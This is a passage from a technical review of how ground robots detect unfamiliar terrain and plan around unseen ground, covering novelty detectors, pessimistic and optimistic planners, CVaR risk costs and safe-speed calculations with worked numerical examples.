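More training data can also make disagreement less useful. With unlimited data on familiar ground, there would be almost no uncertainty left about the networks' settings, but a robot could still encounter unfamiliar ground. Li and colleagues showed that a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting unfamiliar objects as they added training images. They varied only the last layer of one network, so a full ensemble might do better. But networks trained on the same data can still make the same mistake, and all of them might label the algae-covered pond as grass.

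### Density of learned features

A density detector describes each patch of ground with a list of features and measures how common similar lists were in training. If each list is plotted as a point, familiar ground forms crowded areas and unfamiliar ground should fall in empty ones. The usual tool is a normalising flow, a network that reshapes the cloud of points into a standard bell curve through reversible steps, which let the software calculate the density at any point in the original cloud.

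Wellhausen and colleagues compared this method with their autoencoder in sunny conditions. The table shows how often each scored the unsafe patch higher than the safe one in a randomly chosen pair.

| Input | Autoencoder | Density detector |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 39% | 64% |
| Depth | 76% | 81% |
| Colour and depth | 64% | 85% |
| Colour, depth and surface direction | 94% | 95% |

The choice of input mattered more than the choice of detector. For example, a concrete wall and an asphalt road can have the same texture, but a detector can distinguish them by the direction each surface faces. The autoencoder was also faster, at 9 milliseconds per image compared with 43 for the density detector.

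A detector that scores well in this comparison can still make a robot very cautious. When the colour-and-depth detector's threshold was set to let through only 5% of unsafe patches, it accepted just 43% of the safe ones. More varied training data improved this. Images from rain and twilight seemed to help more than extra sunny images, even when the test took place in sunshine.

Li and colleagues question whether density should be used at all, because ground can be rare without being new. In their example, a feature follows a bell curve centred on 0 in familiar data and on 2 in unfamiliar data, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model flags values far from 0 in both directions, although unfamiliar data rarely fall below 0. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar sample, it would rate the unfamiliar one as more unusual about 86% of the time. A rule that flagged only high values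 would be right 92% of the time, but the designer would have to know in advance that unfamiliar data have higher values.

### EVORA

Cai and colleagues connect a density detector to a network that predicts traction, so the features relate to how the ground affects the robot's movement. Their system, EVORA, works in five steps:

1. It builds a map of terrain heights and types. An image classifier with 24 categories supplies the types.
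2. A network converts the map around each cell into features and predicts a histogram of traction values. The histogram can have two peaks, for example where a robot usually pushes through the bushes but sometimes gets stuck.
3. A normalising flow calculates the density of the features, and the system converts it into an amount of evidence, *n*. This works as if *n* earlier measurements supported the histogram.
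4. The system blends the histogram with a flat one that gives every value the same chance. If there are *B* bars and the network gives a bar the share *q*, the blended share is (1 + *nq*)/(*B* + *n*).
5. It rescales the density so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in the training data. If a cell falls below a chosen threshold, the planner adds a cost for crossing it.

Suppose there are 20 bars and the network puts 90% of the probability on one of them. If *n* is 980, that bar's blended share is 88%. If *n* is 5, it falls to 22%, because the flat histogram has most of the weight. This is called an evidential output because it includes both a prediction and the amount of evidence behind it. Unlike an ensemble, it needs only one run of one network.

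The training error accounts for the order of the bars, so when the true traction is 0.9, predicting 0.8 gives a smaller error than predicting 0.1. Cai and colleagues tested several training methods on artificial terrain. When they trained the density detector separately, it ranked unfamiliar cells correctly in 67% of random pairs. Training it together with the traction network raised this to 80%. Also making the training error depend on the amount of evidence raised it to 83%, but this gain was smaller than the variation between training runs.

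They then trained the system on data from one forest and tested it in a simulation of another. As they raised the threshold, the robot avoided more unfamiliar ground and its success rate rose by up to 30%, although its journeys took longer. At a threshold of 0.75, nearly every run succeeded. They had picked two routes to expose the danger of unreliable predictions, so the gain could be smaller on an ordinary route.

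They also tested the detector on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, after training on only 5 minutes of walking data. Vegetation was much taller in the test area than in the training area. The threshold was 0, so the system flagged only cells with a lower density than anything in the training data. Over six trips, Spot reached its goals faster with the detector and needed no help. Without it, the robot got stuck more easily and people had to steer it back to open ground. The researchers tested the planner separately with a small car on an indoor track, where planning for lower-than-average traction gave the best lap times without a collision.

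EVORA's weak point is the image classifier in its first step. The density detector receives the terrain type and height but not the original image. If the classifier labelled the algae-covered pond as grass, the detector would receive data describing flat grass and might classify it as familiar. Cai and colleagues warn that the system could fail when the lighting or season makes a place look too different from the training data.

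### Detecting novelty inside the navigation network

Wang and colleagues put the detector inside the network that steers the robot. Their network, InFeR, was trained on 30 hours of human-controlled driving to turn camera images directly into movement commands. It compresses each image into a set of numbers, then uses them to choose a command. During training, a penalty pulls these numbers towards a standard bell curve, while the network also learns to predict what the human driver did. For a new image, the size of the penalty is the novelty score.

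This should make the detector less sensitive to novelty that doesn't affect driving. In one example, InFeR highlighted a closed door blocking the way, while a detector trained only on images highlighted the texture of the floor.

The researchers tested the detectors on 180 ten-second recordings, half of which contained a failure near the end. The best version of InFeR detected failures more accurately than the autoencoders and the density detector. In 20 live trials on Spot for each type of failure, it detected every blacked-out camera and blocked path, and 90% of moving obstacles that appeared at close range. Using InFeR, Spot also completed a 300-metre route without help, and recovered when it headed towards a railing unlike anything in the training data. These tests mostly concern obstacles and cameras, so they give only indirect evidence about unfamiliar ground.

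### Unfamiliar ground may be safe

A detector that treats all new ground as impassable will cause many false stops. Wellhausen and colleagues' system flagged tall vegetation and shiny reflections because they were missing from the training data. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) describes a costmap that was too cautious where grass met brush and along the edges of drainage channels. The paper links this to a lack of training examples of unusual but safe terrain.

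One solution is to give unfamiliarity its own layer in the map. Bricarello and colleagues predict five effects of the ground on a robot's steps, including slip and energy use, and store the epistemic uncertainty of each prediction separately. They then calculate a cautious score for each effect:

cautious score = predicted score − *λ* × standard deviation,

where *λ* sets how strongly uncertainty counts. They use 0.15, which is a mild penalty. A patch with a predicted score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4 gets a cautious score of 0.74. A well-known patch with a predicted score of 0.74 and almost no uncertainty gets the same result. The separate layers show that a closer look could change the score of the first patch but would hardly affect the other. They also let an operator make the robot more cautious without retraining it. With *λ* at 1, the unfamiliar patch drops to 0.4 and the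 well-known patch stays at 0.74.

Training the network to be uncertain about anything unusual can make it perform worse on ordinary ground. When Li and colleagues tried this with an image classifier, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%. A robot with the same problem might no longer recognise grass in the rain or at dusk.

### Dangerous ground may look familiar

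Failing to flag unfamiliar ground is more dangerous than flagging familiar ground by mistake. If an unfamiliar surface looks like ordinary floor, an autoencoder reconstructs it well, the networks in an ensemble agree about it, and its features fall close to those of many training examples, so none of these detectors flags it.

Li and colleagues show how this happens with a network trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks. When they tested it on dogs, the features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that a detector based on distance was right in only 54% of random pairs. They also measured the best result any detector could achieve by training one on both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector cannot do. On a difficult set of images, even the largest vision network left an error of more than 5%, which no choice of threshold could remove because the features did not contain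 the information needed to tell those images apart.

Sometimes the sensor records a difference between familiar and unfamiliar ground but the network discards it, and better features or more varied training data may help. In other cases the sensor records no useful difference. For example, thin, clear ice on a road can look just like wet asphalt to a camera, and then no detector that relies on the camera image can tell them apart.

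A robot needs another kind of measurement for ground that its novelty detector misses, such as ultrasound for glass or the touch of a foot for slippery ground. The trials on Spot showed that novelty detectors are still useful without these additions, because they catch some unfamiliar ground. But a robot should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the ground is safe.

### Most alarms are false

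Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar ground is rare. Suppose 1 patch in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar patches and 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 patches, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar patches. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1 in 54, are real.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Raising the alarm threshold can achieve this, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar ground. The problem is worse for weaker detectors. Wellhausen and colleagues' colour-and-depth detector rejected 57% of safe patches when it caught 95% of unsafe ones. If 1 patch in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 1 in 600 of its alarms would be real.

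A false alarm does little harm if the robot only slows down for a moment, so a low threshold makes sense. Stopping or calling a person needs stronger evidence. In the example above, an alarm raises the chance that a patch is unfamiliar from 0.1% to 1.9%. If one unfamiliar patch in ten would cause a failure, the risk after an alarm is about 0.2%. That is well below the earlier 30% limit for getting stuck in mud, but well above the 0.03% limit for falling off a cliff.

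The meaning of a 5% false alarm rate also depends on whether the designer counts map cells or stretches of driving. Bricarello and colleagues' map covers 15 by 15 metres with cells 10 centimetres wide, so it has 22,500 cells. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of them, the map would show more than 1,100 false alarms. Wang and colleagues measure how far the novelty score rises above its usual level during each stretch of normal driving, and set a limit that only a small share of stretches exceed. A 5% rate then means one false alarm in 20 stretches. This method, conformal prediction, controls false alarms only on drives similar to those used to set the limit, and it doesn't guarantee how many real failures the detector will catch.

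A robot can also wait to act until it gets an alarm in several consecutive frames. The table shows the results for the same 100,000 patches when the robot waits for three. The last row assumes that half of the false alarms come from patches that look strange in every frame.

| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 95 | 4,995 | 1 in 54 |
| Three frames, independent errors | 86 | 12 | 7 in 8 |
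| Three frames, half of false alarms persist | 86 | 2,499 | 1 in 30 |

Averaging over frames removes random flicker but barely helps with a harmless stain that looks strange in every frame. Frames taken from different positions help more, as they do with reflections on polished floors.

Averaging also delays the response. Bricarello and colleagues give each new frame a weight of 5% in the map, so a sudden change takes 14 frames to have half its full effect. At 2.5 images per second, the speed of Ægidius and colleagues' system, that would take 5.6 seconds. A robot walking at 1 metre per second would by then have covered 5.6 metres and could already be on the unfamiliar ground.

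## Should unknown ground be treated as dangerous?

A planner must assign a penalty to every cell the robot might cross, including cells the sensors have never reached. A pessimistic planner treats unseen ground as an obstacle and lets the robot move only if it can still stop on ground it has seen. An optimistic planner treats unseen ground as passable and changes the route if a closer view shows a hazard. A learning planner uses the pessimistic rule as a conservative prior, a starting assumption that it relaxes where experience suggests the way ahead is safe.

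Theory does not settle whether to treat unknown ground as dangerous. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2018) points out that when parts of a map are unknown and have no probabilities assigned to them, it is unclear what the best plan would be.

### The case for pessimism

A robot that treats unknown ground as dangerous can stay safe without predicting what it cannot see. Every path it follows ends with a stop on ground it has already seen to be clear. If the planner fails to find a new path, or the sensors detect a cliff, the robot makes the planned stop.

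*An Open-Source System for Vision-Based Micro-Aerial Vehicle Mapping, Planning, and Flight* (2018) treats unknown space as dangerous when planning a small drone's flight. It calls the opposite approach, assuming that unknown space is free, "inherently unsafe", even when the drone replans often enough to dodge most obstacles. That assumption works well in open surroundings, where most unseen space is free, but gets worse as obstacles become denser and the camera's view narrower. The same should be true on the ground, where unseen areas are nearly always floor in an empty car park but may well be trenches on a building site.

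Even this drone's software makes an exception to its rule, treating unseen space in a small sphere around the drone as free. Otherwise, a drone that had not yet seen the air beside it would count as already in a collision. A ground robot has the same problem with the floor under its body.

The rule can also take into account how uncertain the robot is about the ground. *Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (2026) describes a planner that estimates ground height between measured points and marks a cell as impassable only if the variance of the estimate exceeds a limit. A narrow gap between two measurements can then stay passable, while a wide area hidden behind a rock is marked as impassable.

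A robot that treats unknown ground as dangerous has to move slowly. *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, 2015) uses a planner of this kind as the baseline for a small radio-controlled car with a lidar. In the paper's example, the car slows from 4 metres per second to 1 as it approaches a blind corner in a hallway, so that it can stop before the part it cannot see. It slows at every such corner, although hallways almost always continue.

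A robot that treats unknown ground as dangerous may also never reach its destination. *FLAP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a planner for drones, notes that this assumption can trap a vehicle in a dead end when there are many obstacles. If the only route crosses ground that the robot cannot see from anywhere it is allowed to go, waiting does not help, because the view stays the same.

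### The case for optimism

A robot will usually see the ground ahead before it gets there. Planning across unseen ground brings the robot to places with a better view, and if it guessed wrong about the ground, it only has to go back a short way, provided it stops in time.

*Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (Hines, Stepanas and colleagues, 2020) presents a careful form of optimism for drop-offs. The team used it on three different ground robots in the Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It is meant for vehicles that can drive down ramps steeper than 45 degrees. Such vehicles would lose many useful routes if they avoided every edge.

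Their software estimates the ground in four steps:

1. It divides the space around the robot into cubes 10 centimetres wide. It marks each cube as occupied, free or unobserved.
2. In each vertical column, it looks for an occupied cube that could be the ground, with enough clear space above it for the robot.
3. If there is none, it picks a free cube with an unobserved cube directly below. The real ground must be lower than this, because the lidar's light passed through the free cube.
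4. The planner treats these cubes as ground, called a virtual surface, and avoids them only where they are too steep for the robot.

A virtual surface beyond an edge shows the gentlest slope that could be hidden there. It follows the lowest line of sight over the edge, so it gets steeper as the robot approaches. With the sensor half a metre above the ground, the surface slopes down at about 6 degrees when the robot is 5 metres from the edge, 14 degrees at 2 metres and 27 degrees at 1 metre.

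Suppose the robot can handle slopes of up to 30 degrees. It keeps going until its sensor is 87 centimetres from the edge. If there is a usable ramp beyond the edge, the lidar hits it before then, and the measured surface replaces the virtual one. If there is a cliff, even the best-case slope becomes too steep and the robot turns away without ever having seen the cliff face.

This only works if the sensor can look down more steeply than the steepest ramp the robot can use. For a limit of 45 degrees, a sensor half a metre high must come within half a metre of the edge. If the sensor is half a metre behind the front wheels, the wheels are already at the edge by then, and the robot's body may block the view. Hines and colleagues therefore put a tilted, rotating lidar near the front of each robot. The robot also has to approach the edge head-on, because it sees much less of the ground behind it.

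In the Chillagoe-Mungana Caves in Australia, the planner first routed a robot straight over a rock cliff towards a goal below. The virtual surface steepened as the robot approached, so the robot backed up and planned a path that avoided the steepest part. At another slope in the caves, the lidar showed that the ground was passable. A robot also backed away from the edge of a platform at a test site.

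Hines and colleagues then compared three rules in a simulation, where falls did no damage. They ran each rule ten times at a trench and ten times at a ramp hidden from the starting point.

| Rule for unseen ground | Stayed out of the trench | Reached the goal down the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Impassable | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Passable | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Virtual surface | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

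The pessimistic robot never went close enough to see the ramp. The fully optimistic one drove into the trench after about 5 seconds, because it could not see the wall below the edge however close it came. The robot using the virtual surface avoided both failures and reached the goal down the ramp in 27 seconds, compared with 25 for the fully optimistic one. The simulated ground was smoother than real terrain, so the robot would probably do worse in a cave.

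The real robots also had a delay of several seconds between the lidar being in position to detect an edge and the costmap showing that the edge was dangerous. In the example above, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel 1 metre during a 2-second delay, more than the 87 centimetres it has left. Hines and colleagues had not yet allowed for this delay and describe a significant risk that the robot would drive off the edge.

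Rounded slopes, which steepen gradually, were also a problem because the robot often reached a point where it could not avoid sliding. Hines and colleagues suggest driving straight down the slope, so that the robot can reverse out, and stopping near the edge until the map is updated. They also warn that when a goal is unreachable, some planners return the path that ends closest to it, and at a cliff that path may end right on the edge.

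The method is particularly weak over water. The map uses only lidar pulses that return, so pulses that the water absorbs leave no record of the space they crossed. If the robot approaches the edge of a platform above a lake, the virtual surface that should indicate the danger may be missing.

### Planning ahead while keeping a safe stop

A robot can plan its route as if unknown space were safe while still treating any unknown space in the next few metres as dangerous. *FASTER* (Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) does this with a drone that repeatedly plans two paths. The main path leads towards the goal through both seen and unseen space. The second branches off before the unseen space begins and brings the drone to a stop in space it has seen to be free. The drone follows the main path and takes the branch only if it cannot find a new pair of paths in time.

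A separate stopping path makes the drone faster because the main path does not need to include braking. If a planner has only one path and must end it with a stop at the edge of the space the drone has seen, the drone has to start slowing down well before that edge. With a separate stopping path, it can keep its speed while new sensor readings extend that space.

In ten simulated forests, a planner that treated unseen space as occupied flew 156 metres on average, while one that used the same search method but treated unseen space as free flew 105 metres. Each reached the goal in nine forests, so the pessimistic assumption made the trip about 50% longer without improving the success rate. Another planner, FASTER, reached the goal in all ten forests and averaged 78 metres, but it differed from the other planners in more ways than its treatment of unseen space.

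Tordesillas and colleagues proved that the drone never commits to a path through an obstacle if its map has no errors and nothing around it moves. The proof does not cover a pane of glass that the map records as free space, because the drone could plan its emergency stop there.

Zhang and colleagues add that a robot with a backup path can still reach a dead end if its main path turns out to be blocked. Their drone keeps one map that marks unseen space as an obstacle and another that marks it as free. The drone may enter space where the two maps differ, but its planner penalises paths that do not let the sensor observe that space on the way.

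None of this lets a vehicle take a blind corner at full speed, because it must still be able to stop before reaching the ground it cannot see. To go faster, it needs a prediction of what is around the corner.

### Letting experience relax the rule

Richter and colleagues gave their car such a prediction. The car repeatedly chooses from a library of short manoeuvres, each ending 2 metres ahead, and picks the one with the lowest total of

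time for the manoeuvre + estimated time to the goal + *J* × *P*,

where *P* is the probability that the car will crash after the manoeuvre and *J* is the penalty for a crash. The estimated time to the goal treats unseen space as passable, so all the caution about unseen space comes from the last term.

To learn *P*, they placed a simulated car at random positions in a simulated hallway and worked out what its lidar would detect. They picked a manoeuvre at random, and a program with the full map checked whether the car could then continue for another 6 metres without a crash. If it could not, they labelled the example as a collision. They described each example with four numbers:

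- the distance to the nearest known obstacle along the manoeuvre
- the average distance ahead to an obstacle or to the edge of the seen area
- the length of the clear straight path ahead
- the speed at the end of the manoeuvre.

When the real car considers a manoeuvre, the software looks for examples with similar numbers and gives the closest ones the most weight. Let *n* be the total weight of the similar examples and *c* the weight of those that ended in a collision. The software also adds five imaginary examples, of which *a* ended in a collision:

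*P* = (*a* + *c*) / (5 + *n*).

These five examples are the prior, and they contain the pessimist's safety rule, under which *a* is 0 if the car has enough clear space to stop and above 0 otherwise.

Suppose *a* is 4 for a manoeuvre that is too fast for the car to stop in the space it can see. In a familiar hallway, there might be 100 similar examples, one of which ended in a collision. *P* is 5/105, or about 5%, and the time saved may justify the risk. In a forest, where there are no similar examples, *P* is 4/5, or 80%. If the penalty *J* is high enough, the car chooses only manoeuvres that let it stop, just as the pessimistic planner does. The software does not need a separate test for unfamiliar places, because the prior largely determines *P* when there are few similar examples.

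This planner chose to turn at 6 metres per second at the blind corner where the baseline slowed to 1. In simulated hallways, it was about 80% faster than the baseline and had no crashes once *J* was high enough. When *J* was very low, it crashed every time. The choice of *J* therefore matters as much as the learning, and depends on how bad the designer considers a crash.

In 25 simulated courses that led from a hallway into an unfamiliar forest, the planner reached the goal every time with the prior and only 3 times without it. Without the prior, the software gave every manoeuvre in the forest the same 50% chance of a crash. By its estimate, slowing down did not reduce the risk, so the car accelerated to full speed.

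The real car also benefited from training in simulated hallways. It completed a narrow course through a laboratory in 11.5 seconds, while the baseline took 23.7. In a building at MIT, it drove from hallways into large open areas unlike its training examples, where it relied on the prior and did not crash.

All of this depends on Richter and colleagues' assumption that the four numbers will differ between places that carry different risks. None of them measures the floor, so a hallway with an open staircase around the corner could produce the same numbers as one without, and the car would take the corner at full speed. A designer could add a measurement that distinguishes the two hallways, but only after thinking of the hazard.

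In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017), a robot navigates with a neural network that learns from camera images. An autoencoder checks whether each image resembles the training data, and if it does not, the robot returns to a safe rule. In familiar kinds of places, the robot was 50% faster than a safe baseline. It can also drive cautiously through a new place while collecting images for further training, so it does not always have to be cautious there. The check can miss the same kinds of unfamiliar images as other autoencoders.

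Experience can also help a robot without overriding its safety rule. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* describes a planner that uses extra information about the surroundings to find shorter routes. If that information is wrong, the robot loses time but still avoids collisions.

Whether to override the rule depends on how bad a crash would be. Richter and colleagues' car saved about 12 seconds on the laboratory course. If a crash loses 10 minutes, the saving is worthwhile as long as the risk for the whole course is below 2%. If a fall loses 10,000 minutes of working time, as in the earlier cliff example, the risk must be below 0.002%. A hundred similar examples without a collision cannot establish that the risk is this low, because they show with 95% confidence only that the risk of one manoeuvre is below about 3%.

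### Averaging the worst outcomes

Many costmaps store a range of plausible costs for each cell instead of just marking it "passable" or "impassable". Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, reduces this range to one number by averaging only the highest costs.

If a patch of ground has a 90% chance of a grip of 0.9 and a 10% chance of a grip of 0.1, its mean grip is 0.82. The CVaR for the worst fifth of outcomes is 0.5, because half of that fifth has a grip of 0.1 and the other half has a grip of 0.9. The patch therefore looks much worse by CVaR than by its mean.

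A setting called *α* controls what share of outcomes CVaR averages. When *α* is 0, CVaR is the mean of all outcomes. At 0.8, it is the mean of the worst fifth, and as *α* approaches 1, it approaches the worst possible outcome. A designer can therefore make a planner more or less cautious by changing *α*.

The earlier rule for crossing used the average loss, which is enough if the probabilities are right, but CVaR is useful when they may be wrong. In the grip example, averaging the worst fifth of outcomes gives the same result as taking the mean grip with the probability of poor grip raised fivefold, from the model's 10% to 50%. Averaging the worst twentieth would protect against probabilities that are too low by a factor of up to 20. CVaR offers no protection against a hazard that the model gives zero probability, such as a pane of glass that the map confidently records as open floor, because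 multiplying zero by 5 or 20 still gives zero.

Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*, used CVaR to plan paths for wheeled and legged robots in places such as an abandoned subway and a lava tube. Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *STEP*, extended the system for the Subterranean Challenge. STEP scores several dangers in each cell, including collisions, high steps, tipping over, slipping and drop-offs, and combines them into one cost. It assumes that the possible costs follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, so the CVaR is

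*μ* + *kσ*,

where *k* depends only on *α*. The table compares a patch of rubble that the robot can see well (*μ* = 0.3, *σ* = 0.05) with a patch of floor that it can barely see (*μ* = 0.2, *σ* = 0.2).

| Outcomes averaged | *k* | Cost of rubble | Cost of floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 90% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Worst half | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Worst fifth | 1.40 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Worst twentieth | 2.06 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

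A bold robot would cross the floor, but a cautious one would choose the rubble. If a better view of the floor lowers *σ* to 0.05, the floor's cost at the worst-fifth setting drops to 0.27 and the cautious robot crosses the floor instead. The robot becomes less cautious as it gathers sensor readings, without needing past experience of similar places.

The bell curve makes the calculation fast but can understate the risk of rare disasters. In the grip example, a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation (0.24) gives a CVaR of 0.48 for the worst fifth, close to the true 0.5, but 0.40 for the worst tenth, where the true value is 0.1. The error is largest for unlikely but severe hazards, such as a hidden hole. Triest and colleagues avoid this by predicting a full histogram of costs for each cell and averaging its worst part.

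*Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* criticises STEP for attaching uncertainty to general risk scores instead of working out how a particular vehicle would sit on the ground. A bump of uncertain height may be harmless between the wheels but tip the vehicle if it is under one of them.

### Deciding when a gap is a drop-off

STEP looks for drop-offs by finding areas where the lidar gets no readings although nothing blocks its view. On its own, this rule caused many false alarms. For example, when a robot turned from a narrow passage into a new room, the lidar had not yet covered the whole floor, so the map showed drop-offs in the gaps.

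Dixit and colleagues therefore added a coverage check. For each cell, the software averages the positions from which the robot had a clear view of it. A gap counts as a drop-off only when the robot is more than a set distance from that average position. If the gap were just a space between lidar beams, a reading would probably have filled it by then.

The check also delays the alarm for real drop-offs. If a robot drives in a straight line and views a gap at regular intervals, its average viewing position is halfway between where it first saw the gap and where it is now. With the distance set at 1 metre, the robot has to travel 2 metres before the gap can count as a drop-off. This delay is harmless in a large room but could be too long at a staircase just inside a doorway. Until then, the robot depends on the general uncertainty in the map, which a high *α* turns into a high cost.

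STEP also uses the strength of lidar returns to recognise water. It marks a gap as water if the returns around the gap are weak, because wet and muddy ground reflects less light. This partly addresses a weakness in Hines and colleagues' method, in which pulses that disappear into a lake produce no warning.

A high *α* can leave a robot with no acceptable path, and STEP has two ways to deal with this. If the robot is stuck, STEP can lower *α* gradually until a path appears. If the robot is already in an area marked as too dangerous to enter, STEP picks a nearby safe spot that the robot can reach by crossing as little of the dangerous area as possible. Both are better than remaining trapped because of a false alarm. But lowering *α* does not make the ground safer, so the robot could go over a real edge unless someone has limited how far *α* can fall.

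In 50 simulations with random maps, robots took short paths when *α* was 0.05 and long detours when it was 0.95. In the Subterranean Challenge final, the robots planned safe paths through rubble, a low cave opening and a narrow corridor with a staircase that a wheeled robot could have fallen down. Dixit and colleagues did not compare different values of *α* on the real course, so these examples show that the method works underground but not how much CVaR contributed.

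### What caution costs

With CVaR, Triest and colleagues' off-road vehicle steered around the unfamiliar cones. Compared with the same network without CVaR, collisions over the whole course fell from 2 to 0 and human interventions from 2 to 1. The slower driving added about 20 seconds, which is clearly worth it to avoid two collisions in a full-size vehicle.

The safety driver was to intervene only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. The remaining intervention did not involve a collision, so the cautious vehicle seems to have avoided two crashes but got stuck once. Each version was run only once, though, so the exact numbers could easily be luck. A different system in the same trial, which used hand-designed costs, was faster than both versions, at 5.23 metres per second, and had one collision.

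The paper also reports 80% fewer navigation errors and a 5% higher speed. The baseline appears to be a network that was not trained to predict unseen parts of the map, so these figures combine the effects of that training and CVaR. Caution alone made the vehicle about 6% slower.

The vehicle adjusts its caution as it drives. Above a certain speed it gradually raises *α*, and below a lower speed it reduces *α*, so a stuck vehicle becomes more willing to take risks. This could prevent many false stops. But a vehicle that has slowed for a real hazard would also become less cautious, and would then depend on its low speed to stop in time.

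The penalty that kept Zuo and colleagues' robot off the simulated cliff edge works in a similar way, by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean cost. On the harder route, the robot fell in 1 of 10 runs with the full penalty, which used a multiple of 1.645, and in 8 of 10 with a multiple of 0.84. For a bell curve, the larger multiple corresponds roughly to averaging the worst eighth of outcomes, and the smaller to averaging the worse half. Moderate caution therefore helped very little, and a designer could not have known this without testing.

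Zuo and colleagues also tried four routes over mountainous ground the robot could see well. It reached the goal in all 40 runs at each setting, and its tilt was similar throughout. The costs in that terrain had little spread, so even a large multiple of that spread hardly changed them. This is a good reason to tie caution to uncertainty, because the robot does not have to avoid rough ground it can see clearly. They did not report how long the trips took or how often the robot avoided safe ground, so the drawbacks of the extra caution at the cliff are unknown.

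### When it is worth going to look

Choosing between pessimism and optimism often means deciding whether the robot should go and look at a possible shortcut. Suppose a known route takes 3 minutes longer than an unseen shortcut, and finding the shortcut blocked wastes 1 minute. If the shortcut has a 50% chance of being open, going to look saves 1 minute on average (half of 3 minutes, minus half of 1 minute). If we ignore the danger of a fall, it is worth looking whenever the chance of an open route is above 25%, but a pessimistic robot would always take the known route.

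Now suppose that a blocked shortcut always ends in a cliff, and let *f* be the probability that the robot fails to stop before the edge. A fall again counts as a loss of 10,000 minutes. Half of the trips lead to the cliff, so the average loss from falls is 0.5 × *f* × 10,000 minutes. This is less than the gain of 1 minute only if *f* is below 0.0002, or one failure in 5,000 approaches. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 approaches without a fall. The ten successful runs at Hines and colleagues' simulated trench show, with the same confidence, only that *f* is below about 26%.

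If the shortcut ends in a muddy ditch and pulling the robot out takes 10 minutes, *f* can be as high as 20%. Fourteen approaches without a failure would be enough to show that *f* is within that limit.

If the only route crosses unknown ground, a robot that treats such ground as dangerous cannot complete its task, so the benefit of inspecting the ground up close includes the full value of the task. That may justify a closer approach for a robot searching a collapsed mine for survivors, but rarely for one delivering a meal.

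## When is slowing down or looking closer enough?

A vehicle that reaches unknown ground often slows down and carries on. Slowing down reduces the damage if the vehicle hits something and gives its sensors time to take more readings. It also shortens the stopping distance, so the vehicle may be able to stop within the ground its sensors have already checked.

### Choosing a safe speed

The stopping distance is

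*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road. It covers 9 metres before the brakes act and another 40 while braking, a total of 49 metres.

If only the next 20 metres of road can be trusted, the car should travel slowly enough to stop within that distance. Setting *d* to 20 gives a top speed of 10.8 metres per second, or about 24 mph. The table shows what happens if the same car detects a hazard 20 metres ahead.

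| Starting speed | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 49 m | 34 mph |
| 30 mph | 29 m | 19 mph |
| 24 mph | 20 m | Stops just short |
| 20 mph | 14 m | Stops about 6 m short |

Starting at 30 mph instead of 40 cuts the energy of the impact by about two-thirds, even though the car still fails to stop in time.

The slower car also has much longer to work out what is ahead. Suppose a strange patch comes into view at 60 metres. At 40 mph, the car must decide at 49 metres whether to stop, so it has 0.6 seconds to examine the patch. At 20 mph it has 5.1 seconds, because it approaches more slowly and can wait until 14 metres to decide. A lidar that scans ten times a second would complete about 6 scans at 40 mph and 51 at 20 mph.

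The calculation assumes an accurate estimate of how hard the car can brake. If the road before the hazard might be icy and the car can rely on a deceleration of only 1 metre per second squared, the top speed for a 20-metre stop falls from 24 mph to 13 mph.

### Slowing down when the model is unsure

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, made a robot's speed depend on how uncertain its neural networks were. The robots had to collide to learn which camera images came before a collision, so the aim was to keep those collisions gentle.

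They trained several networks, each on a different random sample of the robot's experience. Each network takes a camera image and a planned series of movements, and outputs a score that rises with the risk of a collision. If the scores have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the cautious estimate of the collision probability is

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*m* + *λs*)),

and the planner minimises

cost of departing from the task + *c* × *P* × *v*².

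Here *λ* sets the weight of the networks' disagreement, and *c* sets the weight of a collision. Unlike Zuo and colleagues' terrain cost, this one also depends on the square of the speed, so the robot can reduce it by slowing down as well as by steering away.

Suppose a drone's target speed is 1.6 metres per second, the penalty for missing it is the squared difference, *c* is 10, *λ* is 1, and *P* is the same at every speed. In one view, *m* is −4 and *s* is 0.5, so *P* is 3% and the speed with the lowest total penalty is 1.24 metres per second. In another view, *m* is still −4 but *s* is 3, so *P* rises to 27% and that speed drops to 0.43 metres per second. The average score is the same in both views, so the drone flies slower in the second only because its networks disagree more.

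Kahn and colleagues add the uncertainty to the score before converting it to a probability, because networks that disagree widely can seem to agree after the conversion. Scores of −12 and −4, for example, both become probabilities below 2%.

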